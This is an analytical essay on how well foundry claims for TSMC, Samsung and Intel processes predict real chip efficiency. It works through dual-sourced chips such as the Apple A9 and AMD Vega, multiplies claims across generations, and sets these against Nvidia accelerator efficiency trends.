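By TSMC's claims, the result could have been very different. H100 has 1.5 times as many transistors per square millimetre as A100. If each transistor had needed 30% less power at an unchanged clock, as TSMC claimed for N5, power per square millimetre would have risen by only 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). The comparison is rough because the power ratings include memory and H100's circuits may be busier in each cycle. Still, a forecaster who applied the equal-speed figure to the step from A100 to H100 would have wrongly assumed that Nvidia would keep the clock unchanged.

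Unlike a small test circuit, a 700-watt chip also runs hot and draws hundreds of amperes. Heat makes the transistors leak more current. The large supply current makes the voltage drop along the wiring, so the designer has to set the supply voltage higher than the transistors need.

Some accelerators may still operate below the foundry's test point. Power per chip can rise simply because the chip has more transistors, and accelerators run at much lower clock speeds than the processor cores in phones. An accelerator that also runs at low voltage may be in the range where N2's transistors gain the most. Accelerator makers rarely publish operating voltages, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a product runs above or below the test point.

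### How the claims change as a process matures

TSMC's claims for N5 and N3E shifted between announcement and production. Those for N2 and A14 have done so as well:

| Claim | Speed gain at equal power | Power reduction at equal speed | Operations per joule, equal power | Operations per joule, equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2, June 2022 | 10–15% | 25–30% | 1.10–1.15× | 1.33–1.43× |
| N2, December 2024 | 15% (equal voltage in one report) | 24–35% | 1.15× if at equal power | 1.32–1.54× |
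| A14, first figures | 10–15% | 25–30% | 1.10–1.15× | 1.33–1.43× |
| A14, later figures | 16% | 27% | 1.16× | 1.37× |

N2's later figures come from IEDM, an annual conference on transistor technology. The range for power got wider, although one might expect it to narrow as engineers measure more chips. TSMC may have included more voltages or more types of cell. All About Industries was still quoting the old range of 25–30% in August 2026. Koch and Patel, who covered the same conference, give a single figure of 30%.

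A14's revised figures were closer to what one would expect, with the speed gain just above its original range and the power reduction near the middle of its own. A forecaster who had used the top of the first power range would have overestimated operations per joule by about 4%. The largest revision was to N5, whose gain in operations per joule at equal speed rose from 1.25 to 1.43 times, an increase of 14%.

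Choosing the wrong reading matters more than any of these revisions. For A14, the equal-speed gain is 18% higher than the equal-power gain.

### Designs made on two processes

The ideal test would repeat the foundry's experiment with a finished product. It would compare the power used by one design, made on two processes, at several clock speeds. Companies rarely make the same design on two processes because it takes a lot of engineering work, but three cases come close.

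| Design | Processes | Largely unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A9 | Samsung 14 nm and TSMC 16 nm | Functions, clock speed | Physical layout, chip area |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 and 8+ Gen 1 | Samsung 4 nm and TSMC 4 nm | Types of processor core | Clock speed, phone, software settings |
| AMD Vega | GlobalFoundries 14 nm and TSMC N7 | Number of computing units | Clock speed, memory, some circuits |

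In all three cases, the design moved between foundries, so none strictly tests a foundry's claim. They still show how large a process gain appears to be in a product, and how hard that gain is to measure.

#### Apple's A9

Apple had both TSMC and Samsung make the A9, the processor in the 2015 iPhone 6s, probably because neither could supply enough chips alone. McLellan (2015), in *Batterygate, the Scandal that Isn't*, guesses that Apple finished the design for TSMC first and then adapted the layout for Samsung. Both versions do the same things at the same clock speed, so the A9 provides an equal-speed comparison in which any difference between the processes should show up in power use.

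Two publications each tested one phone of each kind. Tom's Hardware's *iPhone 6s* compared two iPhone 6s Plus phones and found nearly all their speed scores within 2% of each other. Ars Technica tested two of the smaller iPhone 6s with the SIM cards removed, according to MacRumors' *Controlled Testing Supports Apple's Claim of Nearly Equal iPhone 6s Battery Life* (2015). PhoneArena's *Most benchmark tests support Apple's claim that differences in battery life* includes Ars Technica's browsing and graphics results.

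| Battery test | Tester | Phone that lasted longer |
|---|---|---|
| Basemark OS II, heavy processor load | Tom's Hardware | Samsung chip, by 10.8% |
| GFXBench, 3D graphics | Tom's Hardware | Samsung chip, by 3.5% |
| GFXBench, 3D graphics | Ars Technica | TSMC chip, by 4.3% |
| Web browsing over Wi-Fi | Ars Technica | TSMC chip, by 2.2% |
| Geekbench battery test | Ars Technica | TSMC chip, by more than 20% |

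The two publications ran the same graphics test and got opposite results. The Geekbench result differs from the others, and Matt Humrick, the mobile editor at Tom's Hardware, called it a "red flag" that something might be wrong with the test.

Differences between individual chips could explain the contradictions. Smith and Ho (2015), in *Analyzing Apple's Statement on TSMC and Samsung A9 SoCs*, note that even chips from the same wafer need different voltages to reach the same clock speed, and that Apple accepts a fairly wide spread. Testing one phone with each foundry's chip therefore can't show whether either chip is typical. They also suggest that Samsung's smaller chip may get hotter because it produces the same heat in less area, and so leak more current under sustained load.

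Apple, which could test many phones, said battery life varied by only 2–3% in actual use. Consumer Reports also found no appreciable difference, according to Ars Technica's *Consumer Reports* (2015).

Apple objected that the stress tests keep the processor at its highest setting for unrealistically long. That is a fair point about phones, but accelerators run under heavy load for long periods, so the stress tests are more relevant here.

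Battery life also understates any difference between the chips, because other parts of the phone use power too. In the Basemark test, the phone with Samsung's chip lasted 167 minutes and the other 151, so the first drew about 10% less power on average. If we assume, for illustration, that the processor accounted for 60% of the phone's power, then Samsung's chip drew 16% less than the other. While someone reads web pages, the screen uses most of the power, so a sizeable difference between two processors could appear as only a 2% difference in battery life.

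The A9 tests therefore show that the two processes were similar, but they don't show which was better. Analysts have still used the chip as a reference point for comparing the two firms. Sources also disagree about which version of its 14-nanometre process Samsung used. Tom's Hardware says it was the early version, and McLellan says it was the later one.

#### Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 and 8+ Gen 1

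Qualcomm's change of foundry in 2022 produced a much clearer difference. Samsung made the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a processor for Android phones, on its 4-nanometre process, and the chip had trouble with heat. Within the same product cycle, Qualcomm released the 8+ Gen 1 on TSMC's 4-nanometre process. Android Authority's *Snapdragon 8 Plus Gen 1 vs 8 Gen 1* calls such a mid-cycle move a first. AnandTech's *Qualcomm Announces Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1* (2022) describes the benefit as a one-off manufacturing gain, which Qualcomm used to raise speed and lower power.

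XDA Developers' *Benchmarking the Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Plus Gen 1 on an Engineering Platform* compared a RedMagic 7 phone, which has the older chip, with an ASUS test device. The benchmark loads parts of the chip and reads the power draw from the phone's battery.

| | 8 Gen 1 (Samsung) | 8+ Gen 1 (TSMC) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak power | 21.88 W | 17.97 W | −18% |
| Peak processor work (benchmark's units per second) | 15.91 | 17.86 | +12% |

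Dividing work by power gives an efficiency gain of 1.37 times. This figure is rough because the benchmark also loads the graphics unit, and power may have peaked outside the processor test.

Qualcomm claimed 10% more processor performance and 30% better processor efficiency on its page for the *Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 Mobile Platform*. The speed claim held in this test, and the efficiency claim looks plausible, though the test can't confirm it.

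The ASUS device also had a performance setting called X-Mode, which XDA Developers switched on. Android Authority's *Snapdragon 8 Plus Gen 1 benchmarks* tested the chip with and without it. With X-Mode on, running the chip at full load used 15% of the battery and the phone's internal temperature reached 50°C, compared with 8% and 37°C with it off. X-Mode therefore changed the power draw by far more than the move from Samsung to TSMC did. The comparison between the two foundries could have had a quite different result in another phone with other settings.

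XDA Developers declined to say how much of the improvement came from manufacturing. If most of it did, two processes both labelled "4 nanometres" differed by about as much as the gain TSMC claims for a full generation.

#### AMD's Vega

Vega is the most useful of the three cases because AMD used the design in accelerators. The MI25 has a Vega chip made on GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process. Its successor, the MI60, has one made on TSMC's N7 process. AMD (2018) presented the MI60 as one of the first two 7-nanometre data-center GPUs.

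The newer chip is nearly the same design as the older one, made smaller. According to AnandTech's *The AMD Radeon VII Review* (2019), AMD kept 64 computing units and the same number of nearly every other block. But it doubled the memory connections, made 64-bit arithmetic much faster and added a few instructions for machine learning.

AMD scaled back its claims for the move. In June 2018, it expected 1.35 times the performance and twice the energy efficiency, according to TOP500's *AMD Previews Future GPUs and CPUs for the Datacenter*. By November, it was claiming 1.25 times the performance at equal power, or 50% less power at the same clock, as HotHardware's *AMD Announces Radeon Instinct MI60* reports. The November claims have the same form as a foundry's and imply 1.25 times the operations per joule at equal power, or 2 times at the same clock.

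The clock speeds and power ratings below come from Overclock3D's *AMD reveals their 7nm Vega Instinct MI60 and MI50 graphics cards*. The peak rates are for the 32-bit format, FP32. The MI25's rate comes from TOP500, and the MI60's comes from Feldman (2018), *AMD Introduces First 7nm Datacenter GPUs*.

| | MI25 (14 nm) | MI60 (N7) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak clock | 1,500 MHz | 1,800 MHz | 1.20 |
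| Peak FP32 rate (trillion operations per second) | 12.29 | 14.7 | 1.20 |
| Rated power | 300 W | 300 W | 1.00 |
| FP32 operations per joule (billion) | 41 | 49 | 1.20 |

AMD used the entire gain to raise clock speed. A forecast of the product's efficiency based on "50% less power" would have been two thirds too high (2 ÷ 1.20 = 1.67). TechSpot's *AMD launches 7nm Vega* noted at the time that the new card's power connectors pointed to a draw of up to 300 watts, despite AMD's graph of the 50% saving.

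The equal-power claim was much more accurate. AMD claimed a gain of 1.25 times, and the rated figures give 1.20. The MI60's additional memory may explain the shortfall. AMD's two claims imply that power draw grows roughly as clock speed to the power of 3.1, so a 20% faster clock should take 0.5 × 1.2^3.1 ≈ 0.88 of the old power. That leaves about 36 of the 300 watts, some or all of which could be going to the memory.

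TSMC claimed that N7 was up to 30% faster than its 16-nanometre process. AMD claimed a 25% speed gain for Vega, and its accelerator gained 20%. The baselines differ because GlobalFoundries made the old chip, but it seems reasonable for a forecaster to expect a drop of this size from the foundry's claimed gain to the product's actual gain.

Those figures are ratings, but reviewers have also measured Vega's power on gaming cards. AMD rates the Radeon VII, which has the N7 chip, at 300 watts and the older RX Vega 64 at 295. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon VII 16GB Review* measured an average of 309 watts for the new card in a stress test, close to its rating. But in HotHardware's *AMD Radeon VII Review*, a computer with the new card ran faster and drew 46 watts less from the wall socket than one with the old card. Techgage's *Power Consumption* found a difference of about 50 watts in a game.

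A computer's power supply wastes perhaps a tenth of the power it draws from the socket, so the cards' own power draw differed by 40 to 45 watts, or about 15% of the old card's rating. The new card's peak clock is 10% higher. Given that increase, AMD's claims imply that the new chip should have drawn about a third less power than its predecessor.

The measured saving is only about half of that, but the test was not a fair measure of the process. The Radeon VII has twice as much memory to power. It also has a better cooler, which lets it hold its top clock speed for longer, so the real difference in clock speed was probably more than 10%. Its memory is also more than twice as fast, which explains some of its advantage in games.

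The old card, AMD's Radeon RX Vega 64, is also a doubtful baseline. Tom's Hardware's *Does Undervolting Improve Radeon RX Vega 64's Efficiency?* found that manually lowering the voltage while raising the card's power limit gave slightly lower clock speeds and significantly lower power use. AMD had set the card to run at a point where a small gain in clock speed takes a lot of extra power, which makes a new process look better by comparison.

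None of these tests checks the claim of 50% less power at the same clock speed. To check it, a reviewer would have to slow the new chip to the old one's speed, find the lowest voltage at which it still works, and measure the chip's power separately from its memory's.

### Apple's A20 Pro

The A20 Pro is the first phone processor on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, according to *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead* (Triggs, 2026). *A20 Pro vs A19 Pro Benchmarks* (Sokolovsky, 2026) reports that the chip's fastest cores run at up to 4.93 GHz, compared with 4.26 GHz for the A19 Pro. At first sight, this 15.7% increase confirms TSMC's speed claim for N2 almost exactly, since it is just above the claimed range of 10–15%.

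TSMC's range assumes equal power, though, and neither Apple's speed claims nor the early benchmarks include a core's power draw. If Apple allowed each core to draw more power, the higher clock proves little about the process. The method used above for A14 gives a rough estimate of the increase. If the process offers either 15% more speed at equal power or 30% less power at equal speed, a 15.7% faster clock would need about 2% more power than before. With 10% and 25%, the bottom of TSMC's ranges, it would need about 17% more. A phone can easily supply that much extra power to one core for a few seconds, so the clock speed is consistent with either end of TSMC's claim.

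The baseline is also slightly wrong. TSMC compares N2 with N3E, but Apple's older chip, the A19 Pro, is made on the later N3P, so it already had some of the claimed gain.

Benchmark scores are even harder to interpret than clock speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Apple's new A20 Pro smartphone chip around 25% faster than its predecessor* reports an early Geekbench 6 score about 25% above the previous chip's. Apple claims up to 20% for the fastest cores, according to TechSpot's *Apple says new A20 Pro chip can sustain twice the performance* (2026). Dividing out the 15.7% clock increase leaves gains of 8% (1.25 ÷ 1.157) and 4%, respectively. These remaining gains are extra work per clock cycle, which comes from the design and the memory. Crediting the whole 25% to N2 would give a speed gain two thirds larger than the top of TSMC's range.

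Apple changed several things that could produce such a remainder. Sokolovsky lists larger first- and second-level caches and 50% more memory bandwidth. The memory chips now sit beside the processor, which lets heat escape more easily and helps the chip hold a high clock speed for longer. Sokolovsky's full specifications include a 96-bit connection to memory and a 36-megabyte cache shared across the chip. In AppleInsider's *A20 Pro succeeds because it was built just for what Apple needs* (2026), Apple executives describe designing the processor together with other parts of the phone, which makes it nearly impossible for an outsider to isolate N2's contribution.

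Most comparisons between successive products have this problem, and it is worse for accelerators. The A20 Pro is consistent with TSMC's speed claim for N2 but doesn't confirm it. No one has yet publicly tested the claim of 25–30% less power at the same speed, because Apple doesn't sell an N2 version of the A19 Pro.

Public tests of A16 and A14 are even further away. Chip designers know more than the public because foundries give them software models of a new process years in advance. Nvidia or Apple can use these models to estimate how much power the same design would need on the old and new processes, but they treat the estimates as trade secrets.

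## Multiplying claims over generations and comparing firms

Forecasting to 2028 requires multiplying the claims for each generation up to then. TSMC has done this itself from N7, a 2018 process, to A14, and gives a total gain of 4.2 times in power efficiency, or 1.83 times in speed at equal power. The same method can compare two foundries, but only if someone has measured both firms' processes at a common starting point.

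### What successive claims must have in common

Chaining works because the middle terms cancel. If E is the number of operations per joule on a given process, then

E(N3E) ÷ E(N7) = [E(N5) ÷ E(N7)] × [E(N3E) ÷ E(N5)]

E(N5) cancels only if it is the same number in both brackets. That requires the same version of N5 running the same circuit at the same voltage and clock speed. Foundries rarely publish enough detail for a reader to check all of this.

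The process version is the easiest detail to get wrong, and confusing N3 with N3E distorts a chain of power claims even more than a chain of speed claims. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*, N3 needs 25–30% less power than N5 at equal speed, while N3E needs 34% less. Multiplying N3's gain over N5 by N2's gain over N3E therefore underestimates N2's operations per joule by 6 to 12%. The abstract of TSMC's N2 paper compares N2 only with the "previous 3nm node", so Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, had to infer from the paper's reference that TSMC meant N3E.

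The best-known density claims are 1.84 times for N5, 1.3 for N3E, 1.15 for N2 and 1.2 for A14. They multiply to 3.3, but this mixes two measures, because N5's figure is for logic and the others are for TSMC's assumed mix of logic, memory and analog circuits. Using logic figures throughout gives 1.84 × 1.6 × 1.2 × 1.23 = 4.3. Using whole-chip figures, including the 1.5 times measured on Apple's phone chips for N5, gives 2.7. The whole-chip figures are the better guide for most products. SemiAnalysis expected most designs to gain only about 30% in density from N3E, not the 56% that TSMC obtained on an Arm core.

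In one case, TSMC's own figures allow a check. AnandTech lists claims for N2 over N3E, for N2P over N2, and directly for N2P over N3E:

| | N2 over N3E | N2P over N2 | Chained | Direct claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed gain at equal power | 10–15% | 5–10% | 16–27% | 15–20% |
| Power reduction at equal speed | 25–30% | 5–10% | 29–37% | 30–40% |

The power figures agree well. The chained speed range reaches too high, partly because its upper end assumes the best result at both steps. TSMC's later single figures agree more closely. Gains of 15% for N2 and another 5% for N2P multiply to 21%, while TSMC now claims about 18% for the two steps combined, so the chained speed is only about 2% too high. TSMC's claims are therefore consistent with one another, at least over a short chain, but this comparison can't show that they are accurate.

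### TSMC's total from N7 to A14

TSMC presented its ten-year totals on a slide at a European forum, as described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*. The slide leaves out intermediate versions such as N3P and N2P. The main generations leave four steps, and multiplying TSMC's separate claims for them gives almost the same totals:

| Step | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed |
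|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 1.15× | 0.70× |
| N5 to N3E | 1.18× | 0.66× |
| N3E to N2 | 1.15× | 0.70× |
| N2 to A14 | 1.16× | 0.73× |
| Product | 1.81× | 0.236×, or 4.2 times the efficiency |
| TSMC's slide | 1.83× | 4.2 times the efficiency |

The efficiency total is easier to remember as four power reductions of 30%, since 1 ÷ 0.7⁴ ≈ 4.2. TSMC probably calculated its totals by similar multiplication, so they add little evidence beyond the separate claims.

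A 4.2-fold efficiency gain over ten years is about 15% a year, which doubles efficiency roughly every five years. At equal power, efficiency rises only as much as speed, by 1.83 times. At that rate, about 6% a year, efficiency takes more than eleven years to double. The same four processes can therefore produce either growth rate, depending on how designers use them.

The higher rate also assumes a chip that still runs at its N7 clock speed in 2028, on a supply voltage that falls with each new process. Multiplying the claims is correct only if each comparison starts at the reduced voltage where the previous one ended, but a foundry is more likely to start each comparison at a normal operating voltage.

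This matters because the power reduction depends on voltage. For N2's dense cells, TSMC reported a saving of 35% at higher voltage but only 24% at lower voltage, according to Semiconductor Digest. Four successive savings of 35% would multiply to an efficiency gain of 5.6 times, and four of 24% to only 3.0 times. If other processes behave like N2, the savings for a chip that keeps its old clock shrink towards the lower figure with each generation, and the estimate of 4.2 times is too high.

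The voltage also can't keep falling at this rate. If lower voltage produced the entire saving, a chip that started at 0.75 volts would end at 0.37, because energy per cycle grows with the square of the voltage. For N2, 0.5 to 0.6 volts is already low. The real drop would be smaller, because lower capacitance supplies part of the saving.

The speed claim is less sensitive to voltage. The same N2 cells ran 14–15% faster at equal power over the whole range of voltages. Multiplying speed claims over generations is therefore more reliable than multiplying power claims, although it gives a smaller total gain.

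### How errors accumulate

Errors compound when claims are multiplied. Suppose each of four claims is wrong by about 5%. If the errors are random, some cancel out and the product is typically off by about 10%. If all four claims are 5% too high, the product is 22% too high.

| Overstatement at each step | After two steps | After four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 10% | 21% | 46% |
| 18% | 39% | 94% |

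The last row uses the difference between the two readings of A14's claim, whose efficiency gain is 18% higher at equal speed than at equal power. A forecaster who overestimated the gain by 18% at every step would end up with nearly twice the true gain. With TSMC's actual totals, the error would be larger, a factor of 4.2 ÷ 1.83 = 2.3, because the two readings differed more for the earlier processes.

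Product shortfalls could accumulate in the same way. AMD's Vega accelerator gained 20% in speed from a step for which TSMC claimed up to 30%. If every step fell short by that proportion, a forecast over four steps would be 38% too high. This example illustrates the compounding, but it is weak evidence for a correction factor because it covers only one accelerator, which also changed foundries.

A forecaster can't simply apply the same discount to every figure a foundry publishes. Foundries might be expected to overstate, because each wants to sell its process and chooses its own test circuit and operating point, but the record is mixed. TSMC's density claim for N5 was well above what finished phone chips achieved, while its early power claim for N5 was lower than its later one.

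### Jones's comparison of TSMC and Samsung

Scotten Jones, an analyst at TechInsights, has made the best public case for chaining. Jones starts from Apple's A9, which both Samsung and TSMC manufactured, and sets the processes they used for it equal to 1. Jones then multiplies each firm's announced gains, generation by generation, with separate chains for speed and power.

The A9 is a reasonable anchor for power because the two versions drew similar power at the same clock speed. It is weaker for speed because Apple ran both versions at the same clock, regardless of how fast each process could go. Jones, unlike McLellan, believes Apple designed the chip for Samsung first, which would make the comparison a little unfair to TSMC.

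An error in the anchor changes every later comparison by the same factor. Errors in the claims are more serious because they can compound over the generations, so Jones needs to check the chain against later chips.

Jones reports that Samsung and TSMC could be compared at three later processes, and that the extrapolations agreed each time. Intel was added to the speed comparison using a second anchor, which compares an Intel processor made on the 10SF process with AMD processors made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. This anchor is weaker than the A9 because Intel and AMD design their processors differently. Jones reports two successful checks for Intel.

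These checks are the strongest evidence anyone has offered for chaining across firms, but Jones's public article gives only their number and outcome. It does not name the three processes or the chips, give the predicted and measured values, or specify how close a result had to be to count as agreement.

Comparing Samsung with TSMC tests only the ratio between their multiplied claims, so even a perfect match would not show that either firm's total is right. If both firms overstated their gains by 10% in each of three generations, each total would be 33% too high, but the ratio between them would still be correct. Jones's method could therefore rank foundries correctly and still poorly predict how much more efficient chips will become.

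Some evidence also counts against the ranking. Jones finds that TSMC moved ahead on power at 10 nanometres and stayed there until the 3-nanometre generation, when Samsung mostly closed the gap. Qualcomm's Snapdragon provides a later point for comparing the two firms. In XDA Developers' rough test, the version made on TSMC's 4-nanometre process was 1.37 times as efficient as the one made on Samsung's. Samsung claimed that SF3, its second 3-nanometre process, uses 34% less power than its 4-nanometre SF4, according to AnandTech's *Samsung to Unveil Refined 3nm and Performance-Enhanced 4nm Nodes at VLSI Symposium*. TSMC claimed the same 34% reduction for N3E over N5.

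If both firms improved by the same amount, TSMC should have kept its lead. Part of the conflict could be because the processes in the phones were not exactly the baselines in the two claims. Still, moving the anchor from 2015 to 2022 changes the result from a nearly closed gap to a lead of more than a third.

### The graph that TSMC removed

Jones also found a serious conflict within TSMC's figures. At the IEDM conference in December 2024, TSMC showed a bar chart of power efficiency for its processes since 28 nanometres. The chart was in one version of the accompanying paper but not the final one. Jones had kept a copy and recreated the bars in Excel, setting the 28-nanometre bar to 1.

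TSMC's announced power improvements over the same period multiply to less than 9 times, which is lower than the total on the chart. The two matched well up to the 10-nanometre process, but from N7 on, each bar rose by more than TSMC had announced. From N3 to N2, the bar rose by 55%, while TSMC had announced 30%. Jones could not explain the difference and suggests this may be why the chart is missing from the final paper.

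Part of the gap comes from units. A 30% power reduction means 1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43 times as many operations per joule, so if the bars represent efficiency, the announced gain to compare with 55% is 43%. Voltage could account for the rest. The 35% power reduction that TSMC reported for N2 at higher voltage gives 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54, a 54% gain, almost exactly the 55% that Jones read from the chart.

The total of less than 9 may have a similar problem. TSMC's power claims from N16 to N2 multiply to 1 ÷ (0.45 × 0.70 × 0.66 × 0.70) = 6.9. That would leave a gain of at most 1.3 times between 28 nanometres and N16, which seems too little for a step that introduced fin transistors. Jones may have counted a 30% reduction as a gain of 1.30 instead of 1.43. But that mistake would also have affected the older processes, where the chart and the announcements matched, so it can't be the whole explanation.

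Whatever the cause, the chart implies that TSMC's announcements since N7 understated its progress. A forecaster who distrusts foundries might have expected the opposite.

In the same talk, TSMC claimed a gain of more than 140 times in "energy-efficient compute" from 28 nanometres to N2, according to Gianfagna (2024) in *TSMC Unveils the World's Most Advanced Logic Technology at IEDM*. That is over 15 times Jones's chained total. Gianfagna does not define the measure, but a figure this large probably includes changes in chip design or packaging, so it should not be included in a chain of process gains.

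### Intel's and Samsung's claims

Without a common reference point, comparing firms' claims shows only how much each firm improved on its own earlier process. Intel measures 18A against Intel 3, and Samsung measures SF2 against SF3.

A forecaster can find three different performance gains for the step from Intel 3 to Intel 18A. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel tested 18A using part of an Arm core. At 1.1 volts, the circuit ran 25% faster than on Intel 3, or drew 36% less power at the same clock speed. At 0.75 volts, it ran 18% faster or drew 38% less power. Intel (2026) now advertises the 18% and 38% figures, along with 1.3 times the chip density. Its earlier claim of a 15% gain in performance per watt still appears in Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

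Samsung's performance and efficiency claims for SF2 fell by more than any of TSMC's claims for N5, N3E, N2 or A14. Samsung (2023) claimed 12% more performance, 25% better power efficiency and 5% less area. When mass production began, the company reported 5%, 8% and 5%, according to PC Gamer's *Samsung's next-gen 2nm node is in mass production*. Wccftech lists both sets of figures with "up to" before each performance and efficiency number, so even the lower ones may be best cases.

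The table combines these claims with TechInsights' density estimates. Dividing each estimate by the claimed density gain gives a rough density for the process the firm used as its baseline.

| | 18A | N2 | SF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Intel 3 | N3E | SF3 |
| Speed gain | 18–25% | 15% | 12%, later 5% |
| Power claim | 36–38% less power | 30% less power | 25% better efficiency, later 8% |
| Density gain | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× (5% less area) |
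| TechInsights' density (million transistors per mm²) | 238 | 313 | 231 |
| Implied density of baseline (million per mm²) | 183 | 272 | 219 |

N2 is about 1.3 times as dense as 18A, although ranking the processes by their claimed gains would put 18A first in every category. Intel could claim the largest density gain because its baseline, Intel 3, was the least dense, at about two thirds of N3E's density. The baseline densities are approximate, but they differ too much for errors in them to change their order.

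A weak predecessor could inflate Intel's speed and power gains in the same way, and an analyst has no microscope image to correct them with. In *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements*, van Gerven (2025) considered it impossible to put Intel's figures in perspective before chips came out. At the time, 18A could be compared directly with N2 only on the size of a memory cell, an absolute measurement that doesn't depend on a predecessor. The cell was 0.021 square micrometres on 18A and 0.0175 on N2.

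The first products on 18A, SF2 and N2 have been of limited help in comparing the three processes. No two of them share a design, so they don't allow the kind of direct comparison that was possible with Apple's A9, which both Samsung and TSMC manufactured.

Another difficulty is that Samsung preferred to compare SF3 with SF4 rather than with SF3E, the first version of its 3-nanometre process, according to AnandTech. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of SF3's claimed 22% speed gain SF3E had already delivered. The label "SF2" may also be unreliable, since Tom's Hardware notes that SF2 is arguably a renamed version of SF3P.

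A similar error is possible with Intel's roadmap. Intel claims that 18A-P is 9% faster than 18A, and that the later 14A is 15–20% faster than 18A. Because both gains are measured from 18A, multiplying them would count some of the improvement twice. By these figures, 14A is only about 6 to 10% faster than 18A-P. Intel also compared 18A with 20A, which it cancelled in 2024, so a chain of claims through 20A would include a process that no customer could use.

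All of this affects the speed index that TechInsights derives from such claims. HotHardware's *AMD EPYC Is First In TSMC N2* cites a Taiwanese news site for values of 2.19 for SF2, 2.27 for N2 and 2.53 for 18A. If these come from that index, they are speeds relative to the processes used for the A9. TSMC's speed claims since N16 multiply to only 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.18 × 1.15 = 2.03, less than the 2.27 given for N2, so the index must also use other figures, perhaps separate claims for the 10-nanometre generation.

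By these values, 18A is 11% ahead of N2, and N2 is 4% ahead of SF2. These margins are so small that one revised claim can change them substantially. If the index used Samsung's original 12% for SF2, replacing it with 5% lowers SF2 to 2.05 and widens N2's lead to 11%. If it used Intel's original 15% for 18A, replacing it with 18% raises 18A's lead over N2 to 14%, and using the 25% that Intel measured at 1.1 volts instead raises it to 21%.

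## How much of accelerators' efficiency gain comes from the process

Leading accelerators' operations per joule have grown about 40% a year, and the process contributed 18 to 43% of that growth, according to simple growth accounting. Designers produced most of the rest by using narrower number formats and building larger matrix units, the circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the clearest example, does about 1.5 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the generation before it, on nearly the same process.

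### Measured trends

The 40% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and describes the leading GPUs and TPUs, whose efficiency has doubled about every two years. Epoch gives the best chips' efficiency for tensor FP16, meaning FP16 arithmetic on matrix units.

A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) had found slower growth. In the 32-bit format FP32, efficiency doubled every 3.0 years across 43 accelerators used for machine learning and every 2.7 years across general-purpose GPUs.

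In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured whole installations instead of chips. Their trend is based on 57 systems, each among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers when it started operating.

| Study | Sample | Format | Period | Power counted | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | Tensor FP16 | Up to 2024 | Chip | 40% |
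| Pilz and colleagues | 57 leading AI supercomputers | 16-bit | 2019–2025 | Whole data center | 34% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 machine-learning accelerators | FP32 | 2010–2023 | Chip | 26% |

Much of the difference between Epoch AI's two trends comes from the number format. Epoch found that an accelerator's peak speed is on average 8 times as high in tensor FP16 as in FP32, and 15 times as high on Nvidia's H100. A chip has one power rating for all formats, so its rated efficiency rises by the same factor. An FP32 trend leaves this gain out. The samples also differ, since the 2023 study included ordinary accelerators as well as leading ones.

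The supercomputer trend includes the power used by switches, cooling and voltage conversion, which have improved more slowly than chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that better data-center infrastructure added less than 5% a year, and they attribute almost all of the gain to newer chips. Their 90% confidence interval for the total gain is 25 to 43% a year, which includes Epoch's 40%.

Epoch AI's hardware database, last updated on 19 November 2026, covers over 180 accelerators, with most figures taken from manufacturers' datasheets. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts efficiency growth at roughly 40% a year. The FP16 efficiency of Nvidia's main accelerators has grown more slowly, by about 31% a year from the A100 in 2020 to the B200 in 2024, based on the speeds and release dates that Epoch AI lists and the chips' power ratings.

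### Four generations of Nvidia accelerators

The table below compares each generation's gain with what TSMC's claims alone would have predicted. The speeds are dense rates, which exclude any speed-up from skipping zeros. H100's power rating is from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, and Rubin's speed is from Nvidia's specifications. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives the power of Blackwell chips as 1,000 to 1,400 watts, with B200 at the bottom of that range, and the power of Rubin as up to 2,300 watts.

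| Accelerator | Process | Dense FP16 (trillion operations per second) | Power (W) | Trillion operations per joule | Gain on previous chip | Predicted by claim, equal power | Predicted by claim, equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | N7 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | – | – | – |
| H100 | 4N, in the N5 family | 990 | 700 | 1.41 | 1.81× | 1.15× | 1.43× |
| B200 | 4NP, in the N5 family | 2,200 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.56× | About 1× | About 1× |
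| Rubin | 3 nm | 4,000 | 1,800–2,300 | 1.7–2.2 | 0.8–1.0× | 1.18× | 1.52× |

The predictions for H100 use TSMC's claims for N5 over N7, and those for Rubin use its claims for N3E over N5. The Rubin predictions are slightly too high if 4NP had already delivered some of N3E's improvement over the original N5.

Foundries' claims about their processes did not predict the efficiency gain at any step from one accelerator to the next. H100's efficiency rose more than either reading of the claims predicted, and B200's rose 56% although its process offered almost no improvement. Rubin moved to a new process generation, but its FP16 efficiency did not improve.

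Over all three steps, however, efficiency rose 2.2 to 2.8 times. The equal-speed claims multiply to 2.2, and the equal-power claims to 1.4. A forecaster who multiplied the equal-speed claims together in 2020 would have come close to the right total for Rubin, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

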